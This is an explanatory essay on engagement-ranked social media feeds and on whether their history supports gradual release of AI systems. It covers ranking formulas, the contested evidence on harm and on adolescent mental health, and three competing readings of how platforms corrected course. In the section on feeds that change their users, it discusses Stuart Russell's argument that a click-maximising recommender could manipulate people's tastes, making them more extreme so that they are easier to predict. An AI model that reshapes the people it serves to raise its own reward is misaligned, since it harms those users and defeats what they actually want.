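# Social media recommender harms as a precedent for slow, contested correction

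## How engagement-based ranking works, and the claim this case is used to test

Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) use software called recommender systems to choose which posts appear in each user's feed and in what order. Since the 2010s the large platforms have ordered their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will click on, watch, like, comment on or share an item. Researchers, legislators, parents and the companies have argued ever since about whether this harms teenagers, spreads misinformation or draws people towards extreme politics.

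The case interests people who study AI safety because social media feeds are machine-learning systems that companies released to billions of people and kept adjusting afterward. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that releasing AI in steps helps developers learn from failures, and the long record of these feeds can be used to test that idea. Critics also compare feeds with AI assistants, which companies train partly on user approval.

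### From newest-first to ranked feeds

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, traces how social media feeds changed in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter users saw posts from accounts they had chosen, roughly newest first, and neither service initially had a button for resharing posts. The reshare button let a post travel from friend to friend, far beyond the author's own followers. Algorithmic ranking goes further because the software can pick a stranger's post if it predicts that the user will respond.

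Amazon recommended products at scale from the late 1990s, and Netflix followed with films in 2000, both based on what customers with similar purchases or rentals had chosen. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s. In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined an affinity score (how much the user seemed to want updates from the poster) with a weight for the type of post, and ranked posts lower as they aged. Engineers set the formula by hand, and the feed still showed posts roughly newest first. Facebook later replaced EdgeRank with machine learning, and in 2018 it adopted a new ranking metric, "meaningful social interactions".

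Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them. Creators responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails, and YouTube switched to ranking by expected watch time. Twitter, now X, introduced its ranked feed in 2016. The same year, the Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok, which was built around recommendations and did not require users to follow anyone. X has since made its ranked "For You" feed the default for all users, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

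Platforms had a practical reason to rank posts. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, so some rule had to determine which 30% they saw. Showing the newest posts first is one such rule, and it favours accounts that post often.

### The formula

Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so the system starts with a rough selection of a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions, based mostly on how people with a similar history responded to similar posts. By Narayanan's arithmetic, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of more than half a million videos.

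The system then combines the estimates into one number:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \times P(a)$$

Here $a$ runs over the actions the platform counts, $P(a)$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $a$ on this post, and $w_a$ is the weight for that action. The model learns the probabilities from data, and people at the company choose the weights. This sum is the core of the ranking objective, the quantity the recommender maximises. The platform orders posts in the feed by score, then makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the screen.

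The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose two posts compete for the top place in one user's feed. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and post B is a quarrel about a local election.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.39 |

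The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases. With equal weights the photograph narrowly leads. With the other set the quarrel scores more than three times as high, because its extra comments and reshares now count for more than the photograph's extra likes. It does not take extreme weights to produce the reversal: with likes and reshares at 1, post B moves ahead as soon as a comment weighs more than 1.125 likes. (The probabilities here are generous. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.)

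Real weights differ by much more than that. In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, as Narayanan noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Notes to the code that X (2026) released in May describe the same weighted sum over fifteen actions, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

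X followed in August with a larger release that included working weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, and forty times the weight of a like for copying a post's link. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reports the same ratio.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and the formula does not count likes or reports that a post has already received. Many people misread this after the release and repeated that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report is 234 and the weight for a like is 0.5. A large weight partly makes up for how rare the action is. In the invented example, suppose the model also predicted a 0.003 chance that this user would report post B, with a report weighing minus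 468 on the scale where a like weighs 1. Post B's score would fall from 1.39 to about −0.01, and the photograph would lead again. So the formula can register dislike if users act on it in a way that the platform records.

Outsiders still cannot rerun the ranking with only a formula. Narayanan noted that Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them for privacy reasons, and that the weights were not in the code because engineers change them too often. The August 2026 release was 10 to 15 times larger than X's previous one, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* notes that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

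### Why engagement can part from what users value

A social media company wants users to keep coming back, and may also want them to be glad they did. It cannot observe either outcome when its software has to pick the next post, but it can observe engagement with every post within seconds, so it uses engagement as a proxy for both goals. The proxy is reasonable much of the time, since people tend to click on what interests them.

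Engagement-based ranking fails when people respond to things they dislike. The published formulas predict whether a user will reply, without distinguishing angry replies from delighted ones. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues that looked for this effect on X. They surveyed 715 users on a standard scale of 19 personal values, then scored the posts in each user's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user has chosen, and in the algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. Some of this gap might appear under any ranking that includes strangers' posts, and a mismatch of values is not in itself a harm, but the result suggests that the ranking errs towards provocative posts.

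*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study that asked Twitter users directly, similarly found that they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them. In the same study, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions they already hold.

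The proxy is also weaker for signals that take less effort from the user. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks or surveys because there were orders of magnitude more views to learn from. But a person can watch a video with almost no deliberation and regret it an hour later. In 2023, Narayanan thought it a good sign that Twitter's formula appeared to leave out dwell time, the seconds a user lingers on a post. X's 2026 code includes it, at 0.004 per second according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so 125 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

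Many engineers would not accept that this is a fault. Narayanan describes a common attitude among them that nobody at the company is entitled to decide what users ought to want, and that if users want less of something, that will show up in the data. This view has some merit, because people's accounts of their own wishes are unreliable too, and a company that overrides behaviour has to rely on its own judgement instead. But the data only reflect wishes that lead to recorded actions, so someone who kept scrolling when they would rather have gone to bed looks the same as someone who was enjoying the feed.

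### Harm that the tests do not catch

Platforms usually check changes with A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. These tests detect a duller feed almost at once. They also quickly detect a feed that leaves people feeling bad by the end of the evening, because those people open the app less often in the following days. Slower effects are harder to detect. If users conclude after six months that an app has done them no good, the company will have made many other changes in the meantime, and few tests run that long. Facebook found in one long test that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

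An A/B test can't detect some harms, however long it runs, because the method works only if what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. If a feed damages an election, the damage affects both groups, as well as people who have never opened the app.

Harm to individuals can also be hard to see in any single case when it is diffuse, meaning small on average and spread over many people. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of teenagers on a platform would have a depressive episode in a given year anyway, and that a ranking change raises this to 10.5%. Among ten million teenage users, that makes 50,000 extra episodes, and no doctor could say which patients were the extra ones. By the standard formula for sample size, a randomised trial would need about 58,000 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A platform that chose to measure depression could assemble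 that many in an afternoon, which few university teams could do.

The detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and the first sound evidence of it, inside or outside the company. If the ranking change in the example took effect in 2015, the company's analysts found sound evidence of harm in 2017, and the first sound academic study appeared in 2020, the lag was two years. For the next three years only the company knew, which is a different failure and needs a different remedy.

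### The claim under test

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the case for gradual release. AI systems have become more useful step by step, so the company prefers to release each step, watch how people use it, and apply what it learns to the next system while society adapts. The history of social media feeds can test one part of this case for iterative deployment, the claim that gradual release exposes failures early, so that developers correct them while they are still small.

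OpenAI had described parts of the method before. Its *Language model safety and misuse* recommends starting with few users, as OpenAI did in the private trial of its GPT-3 model, and its *Our approach to AI safety* stresses that society needs time to adjust. The later statement adds the condition the argument depends on, that progress is continuous. When OpenAI expected a sudden jump, it reasoned the other way and at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of malicious use. OpenAI also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may have to restrict some future systems. The claim tested here therefore goes further than anything OpenAI promises, though people often assume that gradual release delivers it.

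Social media feeds are a good test case because companies rolled out changes in stages, measured the results and kept adjusting for more than a decade. But their routine measurements tracked engagement and return visits, so a developer that looked for harm from the start might do better.

The record would support the claim if sound evidence of harm arrived while few people were affected, or within months of a change, and if companies then fixed the cause because of that evidence. It would count against the claim if a real harm reached hundreds of millions of people before anyone could show it. The claim is that harms will be corrected as well as discovered, so the record would also count against it if companies had the evidence early and acted only when a leak, a court or a regulator forced them to. If the feeds did little damage, years without a correction are not evidence against gradual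 release. If some harms appear only once nearly everyone uses a product, a small first release could not have revealed them, however carefully the company watched it.

It matters, too, what a company corrects. The changes that companies have made, or that governments have demanded, fall into four kinds:

- A change to access alters who may use the product. A minimum age for holding an account is an example.
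- A change to the interface alters the controls and prompts around the feed, as when a company turns off autoplay or silences notifications at night.
- A change to exposure alters how many people see certain items. Facebook demotes some posts, placing them lower in feeds than their score would. The effect can be abrupt: in a simulation by Narayanan, making users 10% less likely to see a post hardly changed its reach, and making them 20% less likely cut it tenfold.
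- A change to the ranking objective alters what the recommender maximises, as when YouTube replaced clicks with watch time.

A platform can make the first three without changing what the formula rewards. Even the fourth may do less than it seems to. YouTube's switch to watch time removed the incentive to put a misleading thumbnail on a video that viewers abandon after ten seconds. But watch time is also a form of engagement, so the new objective rewarded any video that people kept watching, including the ones they later wished they had turned off.

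## Three readings of the record

Writers interpret the history of social media feeds in three main ways. In the slow-correction reading, the feeds did real harm, the public learned of it late, and the companies changed mostly under legal pressure. In the moral-panic reading, the alarm went beyond the evidence, and the dispute has lasted so long because the claims are weak. In the self-correction reading, the platforms found and fixed many problems themselves. Few writers accept any of these readings without qualification, and someone can consistently believe that feeds hurt teenagers but that fears about misinformation are exaggerated.

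### The slow-correction reading

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, makes the best-known case about teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024) he argues that between about 2010 and 2015 a childhood spent on phones replaced one spent largely in play, and that this caused much of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression. He also argues that a teenager who quits social media alone loses touch with the friends who stay, so families put up with a product that many would drop if everyone else did. If Haidt is right, a company can't tell from daily use whether its users want the platform to exist.

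Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, puts more weight on competition for attention. Harris (2019), in *Written Testimony of Tristan Harris*, told a Senate subcommittee that persuasive technology steers the attention of two billion people and is heading for catastrophe. He took his model for a remedy from television. Fifty years earlier, the children's presenter Fred Rogers had complained to the same committee about a race to the bottom in programming. Harris credits the committee's decision, rather than the broadcasters acting alone, with permanently improving children's television.

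Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook with a large set of internal documents, added the claim that the company knew about the harm. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told senators that Facebook had repeatedly put profit ahead of its users' safety when the two conflicted, and that its own research had confirmed the damage. She said outsiders could not check because "only Facebook gets to look under the hood". When tobacco companies advertised filtered cigarettes as safer, she said, scientists could independently test the cigarettes and refute the claim, but they could not do the same with a personalised feed. She likened Facebook's regulators to a transport department that had to regulate cars by watching them drive past.

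Haugen (2022), in *Can we trust tech*, said that engineers who change a ranking system work in isolation, often with little sense of how the rest of the world works, and that their employers discourage them from thinking about side effects. Her example is the 2018 change to Facebook's ranking, which affected roughly two and a half billion people and which she traces to a worry that users were posting too little. In spoken Senate testimony quoted by MIT Technology Review (2021), she said Facebook had admitted that engagement-based ranking was dangerous without safety systems but had not introduced those systems in most of the world's languages.

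The attorneys general of thirty-three states turned the same account into a legal claim in October 2023, when they jointly sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in a federal court in California. They alleged that Meta had designed features to hold young users' attention, and had published reassuringly low figures for harm while its internal research suggested higher ones. Meta disputes the allegations.

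#### Feeds that change their users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a more theoretical argument that explains why people who worry about advanced AI care about this case. Most critics say a feed gives people too much of what they already respond to. Russell thinks it may also change what they respond to. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, said that a system trained to maximise clicks can reach its goal by making users more predictable as well as by finding content that suits them. He expects people with extreme views to be easier to predict, so a feed with no political aim could still push users towards the extremes.

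In an invented example, a user sees 100 posts a day and clicks on 10% of them. A month of angrier posts would lower that rate to 6%, but would leave the user with a lasting taste for partisan material and a click rate of 15%. Over a year, the ordinary feed would get 3,650 clicks. A feed that showed the angrier posts for the first month would get 180 clicks in that month and 5,025 in the other 335 days, a total of 5,205. A system that maximised clicks over the year would therefore choose the second feed, even if it had no representation of politics or anger.

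The example depends on the system planning ahead. A system that only picks the best next post would never start, because 6% is lower than 10%. The weighted sum that platforms have published works this way and gives no credit for changing the user. In 2018, however, Facebook engineers reported using reinforcement learning, which can take later rewards into account, to decide which notifications to send. A feed that doesn't plan ahead can also shift people's tastes by accident, as a television channel can, but that is a weaker claim than Russell's. He acknowledges that his support comes from theory and simulations, and blames the companies' secrecy for the lack of large experiments.

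#### What follows for gradual release

The argument against the iterative-deployment claim has three premises: the feeds caused serious harm, the people best placed to measure it worked for companies that profited from the product, and those companies acted only when outsiders forced them to. If all three are true, social media is a counterexample, because staged releases and constant testing did not prevent the harm.

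Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin extend the argument to newer systems. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris called the software behind social media humanity's "first contact" with a narrow, misaligned AI, meaning one whose goal differed from what was good for people. Belshaw's *The death of consensus reality* quotes Raskin on how simple that software was. It only chose which posts to show, and maximising engagement was enough to do the damage. Carrigan's *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* (2023) summarises the "second contact" as the move from machines that select content to machines that create it. The inference is that if companies could not correct a crude system, they will do worse with a capable one.

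This reading can't be tested until someone gets the data. Haugen and Russell both say that secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring the harm. That may well be true, but it means that a weak study can always be blamed on poor access. Haugen at least asks for the data, and the reform she puts first is full access for research that Facebook does not direct.

### The moral-panic reading

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). In a moral panic, people come to see a group, object or event as a threat to society's values, and the media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, politicians and religious leaders condemn it and propose remedies, and the concern eventually fades or changes. Cohen wrote in a later edition that calling something a moral panic means the reaction is out of proportion, not that the thing itself is imaginary.

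Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, applied the idea to technology. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, named her account after the figure in Greek myth whom the gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. Her cycle has four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A new technology spreads, takes up young people's time, and gets the blame for whatever is going wrong with them.
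2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain attention by sounding tough, and hand the search for answers to scientists.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists lack a theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new thing harms children in general.
4. **No progress; new panic.** Research moves too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology arrives to restart the process.

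The historical parallels are close. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to film and radio crime dramas, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency. His work helped bring about laws restricting comics, but youth aggression remained a problem. A US task force later named television violence a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Orben treats the claim that social media causes depression as the latest in this series.

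The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, takes the history of technology panics as grounds for relaxing. In *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), ITIF introduces Orben's work by mocking "generations of fear mongers" who blamed books, bicycles and email. But Orben writes that evidence did not settle the earlier worries and that people simply moved on to the next technology. The disappearance of the radio panic therefore doesn't show that radio did no harm, still less that social media does none. ITIF's list of parallels also includes only alarms that look silly now. A list of alarms that held up, such as those about cigarettes and leaded petrol, would suggest the opposite lesson.

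Orben also provides some of the other side's best arguments. She draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are apparent, society has built so much around it that control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". If that is right, slow correction may reflect the technology's spread more than anyone's bad faith, and gradual release would have trouble achieving what its defenders hope for. Orben criticizes research for failing to steer technology in time, but she does not say that steering is unnecessary.

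#### The same doubt about misinformation

Joseph Bernstein, then a reporter at BuzzFeed News, questioned the alarm about false news in "Bad News", the September 2021 cover essay of Harper's Magazine. He describes an imaginary American who sees disinformation everywhere but can't quite define it, and cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which half of Americans called made-up news a very big problem. He calls the researchers, reporters and foundations who work on the subject "Big Disinformation". Lawfare's *The Disinformation Industrial Complex* summarises the essay as arguing that anxiety about bad information draws more money and attention than the problem deserves, and that the ideas behind this anxiety largely lack a solid basis.

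Bernstein's sharpest point is that critics who warn that platforms' tools can make people believe anything have accepted the platforms' own sales pitch. Platforms earn their money by telling advertisers that these tools can change what people do. The description of Harper's Magazine's *Bad News* podcast refers to the "mythical power of digital advertising according to Big Tech". Bernstein's point counts against Russell's remark that recommender systems have "more power over human cognitive intake than any dictator in history", because power over what people see does not automatically bring power over what they think.

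*Misinformation on Misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, 2023) lists six misconceptions, three about the prevalence and spread of misinformation and three about its effects. On the first group, the paper argues that the internet consists mostly of memes and entertainment, that scientists study social media so much partly because its data are convenient, and that whether falsehoods spread faster than truths depends on what a researcher counts as false. On effects, it argues that a share or a click does not show belief, that people are more often uninformed than misinformed, and that misinformation often reaches people who already agree with it.

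This argument is more specific than Orben's and easier to test. Its weakest part may be the claim about quantity. Altay told PsyPost that researchers still know very little about visual misinformation such as memes, which makes it harder to find a diet of memes reassuring. He also regards misinformation as largely a symptom of deeper problems such as distrust of institutions. It could still make those problems worse, though, and the six points don't establish whether it does.

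If the moral-panic reading is correct, social media is an uninformative test of the iterative-deployment claim, and the years of argument show only that weak claims are hard to dispel. A false alarm doesn't show that gradual release would have caught a real failure, so the case doesn't give defenders of iterative deployment the support they sometimes want from it.

### The self-correction reading

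Nick Clegg, a former UK deputy prime minister, became Facebook's head of global affairs in 2018. On 31 March 2021 he published a 5,000-word defence of the company, "You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango". The Independent quoted its central claim, that Facebook's systems are "not designed to reward provocative content" and that parts of them reduce the reach of sensational or misleading posts and of posts that fact-checkers have found false. Clegg also argued that users help shape the outcome. He asked people to look in the mirror before concluding that machines had manipulated them, according to City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*.

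Clegg made his argument about incentives in an interview with Platformer the same day, *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*. He said that advertisers pay for Facebook and do not want their products next to hateful posts. Several large advertisers had boycotted the company the summer before. He also argued that a polarising post might keep someone online for an extra 10 or 20 minutes, but Facebook wanted people to still be using it in 10 or 20 years, so provoking them was against its interest. In Facebook's long notification test, sending more notifications eventually backfired, which suggests that a company can have a commercial reason to hold back if it looks far enough ahead.

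Clegg pointed to several corrections. Facebook had shifted its ranking towards friends and family, was asking more users in surveys what they found meaningful, and was making the tabs for a newest-first feed and for chosen favourites more prominent. He said that hate speech had fallen to about 0.07% or 0.08% of what people saw. Other companies gave similar accounts. Maggie Stanphill, a Google director who spoke at the same 2019 hearing as Harris, described the company's programmes for users' "digital wellbeing" (*Testimony of Maggie Stanphill*, 2019).

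The general argument for this reading comes from defenders of trial and error. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society that demands proof of safety before trying anything gives up the learning that makes people safer. The policy analyst Adam Thierer applied this argument to the internet in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that companies should be free to experiment by default and that regulators should step in when someone can show serious harm. Both oppose the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces a technology. Orben, too, calls that principle extreme and warns that it neglects the benefits of new technology. Clegg doesn't reject regulation. Thought Economics' *How to Save the Internet* quotes him calling it "ludicrous" to say that all regulation holds back innovation.

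On this reading, social media is evidence that iterative deployment works. Companies released products without knowing every consequence, then measured what happened. Users and advertisers gave them reasons to fix what went wrong, and the problems shrank.

But the timing and causes of these corrections are open to dispute. The Independent noted that Facebook began to suppress certain borderline material only in 2018, after Mark Zuckerberg explained that sensational posts are shared more wherever the company sets the limit on what it allows. By then, machine learning had been ordering the feed for years. It is also hard to describe the boycott, in which advertisers left in public protest, as a company correcting itself. A reply to Clegg in Tech Policy Press attacked what it called the myth of the empowered user, because offering controls assumes that people make free and informed choices about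 a system built to keep them using it.

The hate speech figure is also consistent with both sides' readings. If a billion people each saw 100 items a day, a rate of 0.07% to 0.08% would mean 70 to 80 million views of hate speech daily. A falling rate is progress, but the remaining number of views can still be large. The rate is also an average, so a country whose language Facebook's filters handle badly could have a far higher rate without changing the global figure much.

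### Where the readings part

Much of the dispute over harm is about how large it is and who suffers it. Altay and his co-authors don't deny that some people believe false stories, and Clegg concedes that social media plays some part in polarisation. The slow-correction reading holds only if the effect was large enough, or concentrated enough in vulnerable people, to have justified earlier action. Orben's history suggests checking which people and uses the studies group together, because early research on a new technology tends to treat all children and all uses as alike. That error can lead people to worry about all children when only a few are at risk, or to miss serious harm to a few because the average effect is small.

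On visibility, Haugen holds that people inside Facebook knew and everyone else was guessing. Clegg agreed in 2021 that progress needed more independently vetted data, and said the company had given outside researchers unprecedented amounts for a study of the 2020 US election. Both sides therefore made similar requests of Facebook, but they differ on what the data would show and on whether a company would keep sharing them if the results were bad.

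The dispute over corrections is partly about what counts as one. A platform can add a newest-first tab without changing its default ranking. Clegg can fairly call this a response to users, and Haugen can reply that the company knew of stronger measures and refused them. A change made a few weeks after an internal finding favours the self-correction reading, while one made a few weeks after a leak or lawsuit favours the slow-correction reading. A change that does no measurable good best fits the moral-panic reading, unless it was too weak to be a useful test.

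Whether the lesson carries over to AI depends on the other answers and on how closely AI resembles social media recommenders. Harris and Raskin see the same kind of mistake in both, where a machine pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want. Someone who believes in self-correction could agree and still draw the opposite lesson, that developers should release products, measure the results and adjust. Someone persuaded by Orben would expect new claims about addiction and lost children, with researchers starting from nothing again, and would want to know whether the evidence was better this time.

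| Point in dispute | Slow-correction reading | Moral-panic reading | Self-correction reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there harm? | Yes, and better data will show it more clearly | Little, and estimates will shrink as studies improve | Some, and it falls once companies act |
| Who could see it? | Company staff, well before outsiders | No one, because open data will reveal little that is new | Companies first, through their own tests |
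| What produced corrections? | Leaks, lawsuits and regulators | Public alarm, with little benefit from the changes | Company research, users and advertisers |
| Does the case carry over to AI? | Yes, and stronger systems will do more harm | Only the pattern of alarm does | Yes, and the same method should work |
| The iterative-deployment claim | A counterexample | An uninformative case | Support |

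## Did the feeds harm adolescents' mental health?

Arguments about teenagers and social media often fail to separate three claims. The first is that social media use in general makes young people more depressed or anxious. The second is that particular features do, such as public like counts or messages from strangers. The third is that the ranking objective does, so the same app would cause less damage if its software maximised something other than engagement. Nearly all the evidence concerns use in general, while the comparison with AI systems rests mostly on the ranking objective.

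Most studies report results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much an outcome varies between people. If mood follows a bell curve, someone one SD above average feels better than about 84% of people.

### Trends and correlations

Young Americans became more distressed. The number of 18- to 23-year-olds who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, linked the rise to phones and social media. Her studies, summarised in *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, used surveys of about 507,000 to 1.1 million US adolescents. They found that depressive symptoms increased from 2010 onward, and that adolescents who spent more time on screens reported more depression and less happiness.

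Timing alone is weak evidence that the feeds caused harm, because a lot else changed after 2010. Differences between countries also complicate the case. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, compare young people's ratings of their own lives with those from 2006–2010. The ratings fell only in Western Europe and in the group made up of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, although young people elsewhere use social media just as much. Jonathan Haidt and his research partner Zach Rausch, who wrote a chapter of the same report, point to a rise in loneliness at school in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. Both findings may be right, since a lonelier pupil can still rate life as good. But if social media drove the decline in ratings, something else must explain why it did so much more damage in some regions.

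Researchers have argued for longer about the correlations. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, suspected that researchers were choosing whichever analysis gave a striking result. According to *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* (Collis and Eggers, 2022), Orben and Przybylski took survey data on about 350,000 people, ran every combination of statistical choices they could, and reported all the results. They found a small negative association between digital technology use and adolescent wellbeing. Twenge's correlations were small too, between −0.01 and −0.11 depending on the activity, so the two sides mostly disagree about what a small correlation means.

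Twenge argues that a correlation hides the people who matter, the heavy users. In *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, she notes that teenagers who use no digital media are often slightly worse off than those who use it for about an hour a day, and that wellbeing then declines as use increases. A correlation fits a straight line to this curve, so it understates how steeply wellbeing declines among heavy users. When Orben and Przybylski published a similar result from time diaries, Twenge, Blake and colleagues replied in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (2020) that, in the same data, twice as many heavy users as light users had depression. They listed six analytic decisions that they said had shrunk the link.

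Social media use can be weakly correlated with depression even when heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed. Suppose a quarter of girls are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of the other girls. The correlation between heavy use and depression is then only 0.13, and use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression. Studies have found similar figures. In a British study of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds that Haidt and Rausch cite, those who spent five hours or more a day on social media, including about a quarter of the girls, were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. In 2022 Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.13 between social media use and depression, and 0.18 between use and anxiety.

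Hancock's abstract, however, led with a correlation of 0.01 for overall wellbeing, which combined depression and anxiety with happiness and social life. Haidt and Rausch object that this "blending" dilutes the link with the disorders they are worried about. They have a point if the question is whether social media makes girls depressed, but a measure of whether teenagers are better or worse off overall should include gains in social life.

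A 2023 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which cited Hancock's analysis prominently, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Mark Zuckerberg later cited the report to the Senate. In 2023 the US Surgeon General also warned that heavy use posed a "profound risk" to young people's mental health. Official summaries can diverge partly because they draw on different sources. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three high-profile reports on the subject and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources.

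These correlations do not establish cause. Unhappy teenagers may use their phones more, or something else, such as losing a friend, may lead to both low mood and more phone use. Researchers try to separate these explanations by following the same people over time to see which change comes first. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, found effects that were "small at best", ran in both directions and differed between boys and girls. Haidt and Rausch cite more recent cohorts. Among 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of depression and anxiety, and in a large US study of child development, increases in social media use came before increases in depression. The psychologist Candice Odgers has interpreted the literature as showing that young people who already have problems use platforms more. Haidt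 and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support her interpretation.

Even when a change in social media use comes before a change in mental health, a third factor may have caused both. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested how badly this can mislead researchers. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), they ran a large experiment on adults, then analysed the same participants with the usual non-experimental methods, including comparisons of one person over time. The non-experimental results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This weakens the evidence from cohort studies, whether they find harm or not.

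### Facebook arrives on campus

Facebook's early history provides better evidence. The company admitted US colleges a few at a time between its launch at Harvard in February 2004 and its opening to the public in September 2006. Braghieri and his co-authors collected the dates when 775 colleges gained access, many from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They matched these dates to more than 430,000 answers to a national survey of students' health.

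Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If college A gets Facebook and college B does not yet have it, the estimated effect is

$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting B's change removes the effect of anything that affected students everywhere, such as a bad job market. The method assumes that mental health at the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. That is questionable here, because Facebook went first to selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. The researchers therefore checked whether trends differed before Facebook arrived, and compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time.

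Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found that Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD. This is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every hundred. The effect was largest among students whose sex, age and other fixed traits already put them at risk, and it grew with exposure over the two and a half years the data covered. Under assumptions they call relatively strong, Facebook would explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

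The study is limited because its survey did not ask who used Facebook, only about 37% of those invited responded on average, and college students are older than most of the adolescents in the dispute. Facebook was also a very different product then. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), from Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, points out that it had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content. Yet the Surgeon General's advisory on social media cited the study.

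By studying whole campuses, Braghieri and his co-authors measured an effect on a community, which most experiments miss. An individual-level test changes the experience of some users while everyone else's stays the same, so it doesn't capture the system-level effect of changing it for everyone, including how friends respond. The two effects can even have opposite signs. When Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students in 2023 what they would have to be paid to give up an app for a month, the averages were $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If most others on campus gave it up too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average students would pay to be rid of it. Australia's age limit of 16, in force since December 2025, may in time provide another test of the system-level effect.

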